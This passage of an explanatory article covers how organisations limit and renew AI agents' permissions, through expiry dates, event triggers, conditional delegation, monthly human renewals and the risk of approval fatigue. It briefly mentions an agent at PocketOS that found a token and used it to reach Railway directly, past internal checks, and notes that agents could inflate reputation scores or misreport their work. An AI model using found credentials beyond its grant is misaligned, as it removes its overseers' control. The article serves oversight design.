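A survey suggests that few organisations start with limits this explicit. The research firm EMA questioned 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence, a company that sells security products for agents. According to TechInformed, a business technology news site, 94% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required.

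The security company Illumio ran a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). It found that 70% of organisations have handed AI some decisions or actions that a person had to approve a year earlier, and that 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Illumio sells software that restricts which of a company's systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents need tighter boundaries.

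An organisation could be counted in the 70% after letting agents make only one minor type of decision without sign-off. The 49% is more informative because it came from a more specific question about visibility, whereas 84% of respondents had claimed visibility when the question was more general.

Most respondents (69%) also considered it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every danger. But when Illumio asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, the least popular answer according to Zorz. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, thinks this is because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. Organisations plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Setting an end date at the start at least gives them a fixed date for doing so.

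### Four ways for a permission to end

The simplest way to end a permission is to give it an expiry date. The service only has to compare the date with the clock, and the permission ends even if the person who granted it has left and nobody else knows it exists. However, expiry dates also end permissions that the organisation still needs.

A permission can instead end once the agent reaches a set amount of money or number of actions, such as $500,000 or 800 invoices. This limits a busy agent well, but an idle agent keeps its permission because it never reaches the limit. Even with a limit of 20 uses, Crane's token at PocketOS could still have worked on the day the agent found it.

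Some permissions should end when a particular event happens. For the procurement agent, likely events are the purchasing manager leaving, the vendor replacing the model, or a supplier's contract ending. The company has to decide beforehand what should stop after each event. When a supplier's contract ends, only payments to that supplier need to stop. If the vendor replaces the model, the company might suspend the whole permission until somebody has tested the new one. If the manager leaves, the company might suspend it until a successor accepts responsibility.

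A permission can also end when its purpose is complete. If the furniture maker used a second agent to pay 300 old invoices, that agent's permission could end when the last one was paid. The main procurement agent's permission can't end this way, because the company will always have bills. It would be unwise to let an agent decide when its own work is complete, because it would keep its permission for as long as it continued the task. The payment service can instead count the payments and end the permission after the 300th.

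These expiry conditions work best together. The March grant could have expired at the end of the month, once the agent had paid $500,000, when the manager left, or when the model changed, whichever came first.

### When the purpose ends before the permission

A time limit on an agent's permission is only an estimate of how long its purpose will last. Suppose a company's finance director has an agent collect confidential accounts for a board presentation, with permission that lasts until six in the evening. The board approves the presentation at two o'clock, after which nobody has a reason for the agent to have the accounts. At five past two the agent is still collecting them, and no alarm goes off because its token is valid and the access rules allow each request.

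If work takes longer than expected and the token expires, the system typically issues a new one without anyone considering whether the work is still worth doing. Shorter token lifetimes don't solve this. A system that replaces credentials every night could give an agent a new set at 3 a.m. for a project that managers cancelled the previous afternoon. Access checks establish whether an agent may make a particular request now, not whether the work behind it should continue.

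A permission could end when a particular event happens instead of at a fixed time. This works well if staff already record the event in software. For example, an engineer may track a fault in a support ticket and let an agent read a live database to investigate it. Closing the ticket, which the engineer would do anyway, can immediately end the agent's access.

It works less well for the board presentation. The board's approval may not appear in any system until somebody types up the minutes, so the finance director would have to remember to stop the agent. The hinge dispute is harder still because nobody recorded it.

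Event triggers can also fail silently. If the connection between the staff list and the list of grants breaks, no departure notices arrive, just as if nobody had left. An expiry date is a useful backstop because it takes effect without any message.

A company could go further by keeping a separate record of each agent's purpose, including the conditions under which that purpose remains valid, and making every service check the record before accepting a request. This would deal with the project that managers cancelled, provided that one of them updated the record. Someone would still have to notice that a purpose had ended. For ongoing work like paying invoices, a person has to consider from time to time whether the company still wants it done on the same terms.

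### Conditions checked at every action

Software can test dates and events in the same way. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) define conditional delegation as authority that an agent may use only while certain conditions hold. In one of their examples, an employee lets an agent read her email only from inside the company's network. Temporal delegation is the special case where the conditions concern time, such as an expiry date or an earliest start.

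Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, criticise ordinary tokens because their contents stay the same after a server has issued them. Their system instead keeps a live map of who has delegated what to whom, and consults it before each action. An agent may use a resource only if there is a person for whom all of the following are true:

1. The person has permission to use the resource.
2. An unbroken chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and every condition in the chain holds at that moment.
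3. The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the resource belongs.

In one example, a user, Bob, delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in the engineering department, and Bob may view a folder there, so the agent may view it too. The agent loses access when the hour ends and the delegation expires, or if somebody removes its session from the department.

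The first requirement helps when people leave. If the IT department removes Bob's access to the folder, the agent loses its access at the next check, unless another person with access has delegated to it. Nobody has to remember Bob's grant. At the furniture maker, the agent would have stopped paying invoices on the purchasing manager's last day in August. This would have been inconvenient, but the successor would have discovered the agent that morning.

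The company could also make payment conditional on having no dispute with the supplier. If the manager had recorded a dispute with the hinge supplier in July, the September payment would have failed. As with the board's decision, the condition only works if somebody records the dispute first.

Checking this often takes little computing time. Ibrahim and Li built artificial organisations modelled on Google Drive and Slack, and timed checks with and without their additional rules. In the largest organisation, which had about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, roughly 30% longer than without the rules. The average time more than doubled because a few checks were slow. Both delays are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

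The method protects only resources that an agent has to reach through a checkpoint. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found, so a map of delegations inside PocketOS would not have stopped it.

### Standing permission for small, reversible tasks

Human review takes much more time and effort than an automatic check, so organisations have to decide which actions need it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, bases this largely on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo the action. An agent can discard a draft email, but it cannot take back an email it has sent or restore a database it has deleted.

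The framework would, by default, give agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. Agents would qualify through attributes such as membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a good reputation score. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, agents would instead receive just-in-time permission, which a person might have to approve first.

Paying an invoice is hard to classify on this basis. If the furniture maker mistakenly pays $600 to a supplier it uses every week, it can probably deduct the money from the next bill, but money sent to a fraudster's account is usually gone. The company could give the agent standing permission to pay established suppliers up to $2,000, and have the manager approve larger sums, new suppliers and any change of bank details. If one invoice in 20 needed approval, the manager would get two requests a day.

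A single token may cover many actions, some easier to reverse than others. Crane could easily have undone a mistaken change to a web address, but his token also allowed him to delete a database. Under the framework, permissions should therefore specify the allowed operations, such as reading certain rows of a table, as well as the tool or data. Small payments can add up, which is a good reason to combine a standing permission with a cap on the total.

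One weakness of reputation scores, acknowledged in the framework, is that agents could improve them by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The furniture maker's agent could earn a misleadingly high score without trying to, because a year of correctly paid $600 invoices is weak evidence that it will handle a $9,000 one properly. Cancelling tokens when an agent's score falls would not help if the agent keeps doing exactly what the manager asked in March, so its standing permission should also have an end date.

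### A monthly renewal

A renewal is a new decision by a named person that a grant should continue. The official advice on agents does not require renewals, so the furniture maker would have to design its own renewal process. Suppose each approval lasts 21 working days and the current one ends on 31 July.

The company should name the approver, and a deputy, when it makes the grant. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be accountable for the outcome, while the head of security should be responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly somebody can stop it. At the furniture maker, the purchasing manager would decide on renewal. The company should not leave that decision to another AI system, although 26% of respondents in Illumio's survey were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access without supervision.

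#### What the manager sees

On 24 July, the manager receives a one-page summary. Software compiles it from the payment service's records, because the agent's own account of its work might be incomplete or wrong.

The page begins with what the agent has done. Since the last renewal it has paid 640 invoices for a total of $384,000, and the largest was $9,400. The payment service refused 11 requests, and staff later questioned three payments. The page then lists permissions the agent has not used. It has not paid 58 of the 180 suppliers on its list since March, and it has never used its access to the foreign currency account. The last part lists changes since the original grant, newest first. Two suppliers have changed their bank details this month, and the vendor replaced the model in June.

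The page should also include a question that nobody can answer from these records: is there any supplier on the list that the company would not want to pay today? The manager has spent part of July arguing about broken hinges, so the question would probably bring that dispute to mind. Without it, the manager might never connect the dispute with the agent.

#### Renewing, narrowing or ending

The manager can renew the grant, narrow it or end it, and the form should not preselect any of these. Renewal gives the agent another 21 working days and another $500,000, and unspent money does not carry over. To narrow the grant, the manager might remove the hinge supplier, the 58 unused suppliers and the foreign currency account. If the $9,400 invoice was unusual, the manager could also lower the limit to $5,000 and approve any larger invoices personally.

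The manager cannot use the form to widen the permission. Anyone who wants a higher limit or a new tool has to make a new grant and explain why, so that an agent's authority cannot grow through routine paperwork.

#### If nobody answers

If the manager has not replied after three working days, the request goes to the deputy. If the deputy does not reply either, the grant ends on 31 July. If it were extended automatically, the company would again be unable to tell whether someone had decided to keep it or had forgotten to end it.

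Suppliers still need their money, however. The agent could continue to match invoices with orders and deliveries, and leave them in a queue for a person to pay. This would delay some payments, but the agent would no longer have any authority over the bank account. (Payments that the bank had already accepted would need separate attention.)

Some organisations cannot stop an agent so abruptly. A hospital whose agent orders medicines could include a smaller emergency permission in the original grant. For the furniture maker, this might allow five more working days with a limit of $1,000 per invoice, or at most $200,000 in all. The emergency permission would end after those five days, whether or not anyone had replied.

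### Linking each payment to the latest renewal

Suppose the manager overlooks the hinge supplier in July and leaves in August. The successor completes the next renewal on 28 August and removes the same-day transfer tool that the IT department has just added. In September, the agent pays the hinge supplier's invoice. The payment service would store the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
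| Action | $1,850 to the hinge supplier, 14 September, 10:32 a.m. |
| Agent | The model, instructions and tools in use at that time |
| Original grant | Former purchasing manager, 9 March |
| Latest renewal | New purchasing manager, 28 August. Narrowed by removing same-day transfers |
| What the approver saw | A stored copy of the summary and the approver's answers |
| Scope in force | The supplier list, limits and conditions as of 28 August |
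| Checks before payment | Order and delivery matched. $231,400 of the $500,000 cap already used |
| Who could have stopped it | The new purchasing manager or the deputy, by narrowing or ending the grant |

The record still doesn't include a person's decision to make this payment, because nobody made one. But an auditor now has to account for only 17 days between the last human decision and the payment, instead of about six months, and the person who made that decision still works at the organisation.

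The stored summary protects the new manager from unfair blame. If it shows no sign of a dispute, the auditor has little reason to criticise the renewal and should look instead at what the old manager passed on before leaving. If it includes a note about the hinges, the new manager should explain the renewal.

The payment service has to record the renewal's number when it makes the payment, because working out later which approval was in force can be difficult if staff have changed the supplier list several times. The company should also keep the renewal records for as long as it keeps the payment records, since either is much less useful without the other.

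### Approval fatigue and expired credentials

Renewal can easily become a formality. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue".

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test described by the software blog Hyrax, in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was using these results to justify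 replacing manual approval with the classifier for most customers. However, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a February 2026 study by Anthropic, in which new users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent while at the computer, but it doesn't work for an agent that pays invoices while the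 manager is in a meeting.

Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. They rejected single commands much less often. A plan may contain more to disagree with, so this doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a manager will think harder about one summary a month than about 40 requests a day.

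Many companies have access reviews, in which managers regularly confirm that their staff still need the permissions they hold. These reviews can also encourage routine approval. Managers will soon hear about it if they remove a permission that somebody needs, but they may never hear about an unnecessary one they left in place. If the list contains 200 entries with names like "FIN_AP_RW_02", it is easiest to approve them all. Knight Capital's yearly certificate had a similar weakness. Managers can refuse more easily if the review shows which permissions nobody has used, because removing those is unlikely to interrupt anyone's work.

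End dates can also stop work that everybody wants to continue. Digital certificates, which programs use to prove their identity, have fixed end dates. In December 2018, a certificate expired in network software that Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2, and up to 32 million people lost mobile data for most of a day. In February 2020, an expired certificate made Microsoft Teams unavailable for about three hours. Ericsson and Microsoft had failed to renew the certificates in time. This risk is why the furniture maker's procedure starts a week before the end date and involves a deputy.

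The time needed for renewals also grows with the number of agents. If the purchasing manager spends half an hour on each monthly summary, one agent takes six hours a year. A company with 200 agents on the same schedule would need 1,200 hours, and managers responsible for several agents would soon start approving renewals without reading the summaries. The company would do better to save monthly renewals for agents that can spend money, delete records or change other people's access. An agent that only looks up delivery times could be renewed yearly, or sooner if somebody gives it a new tool.
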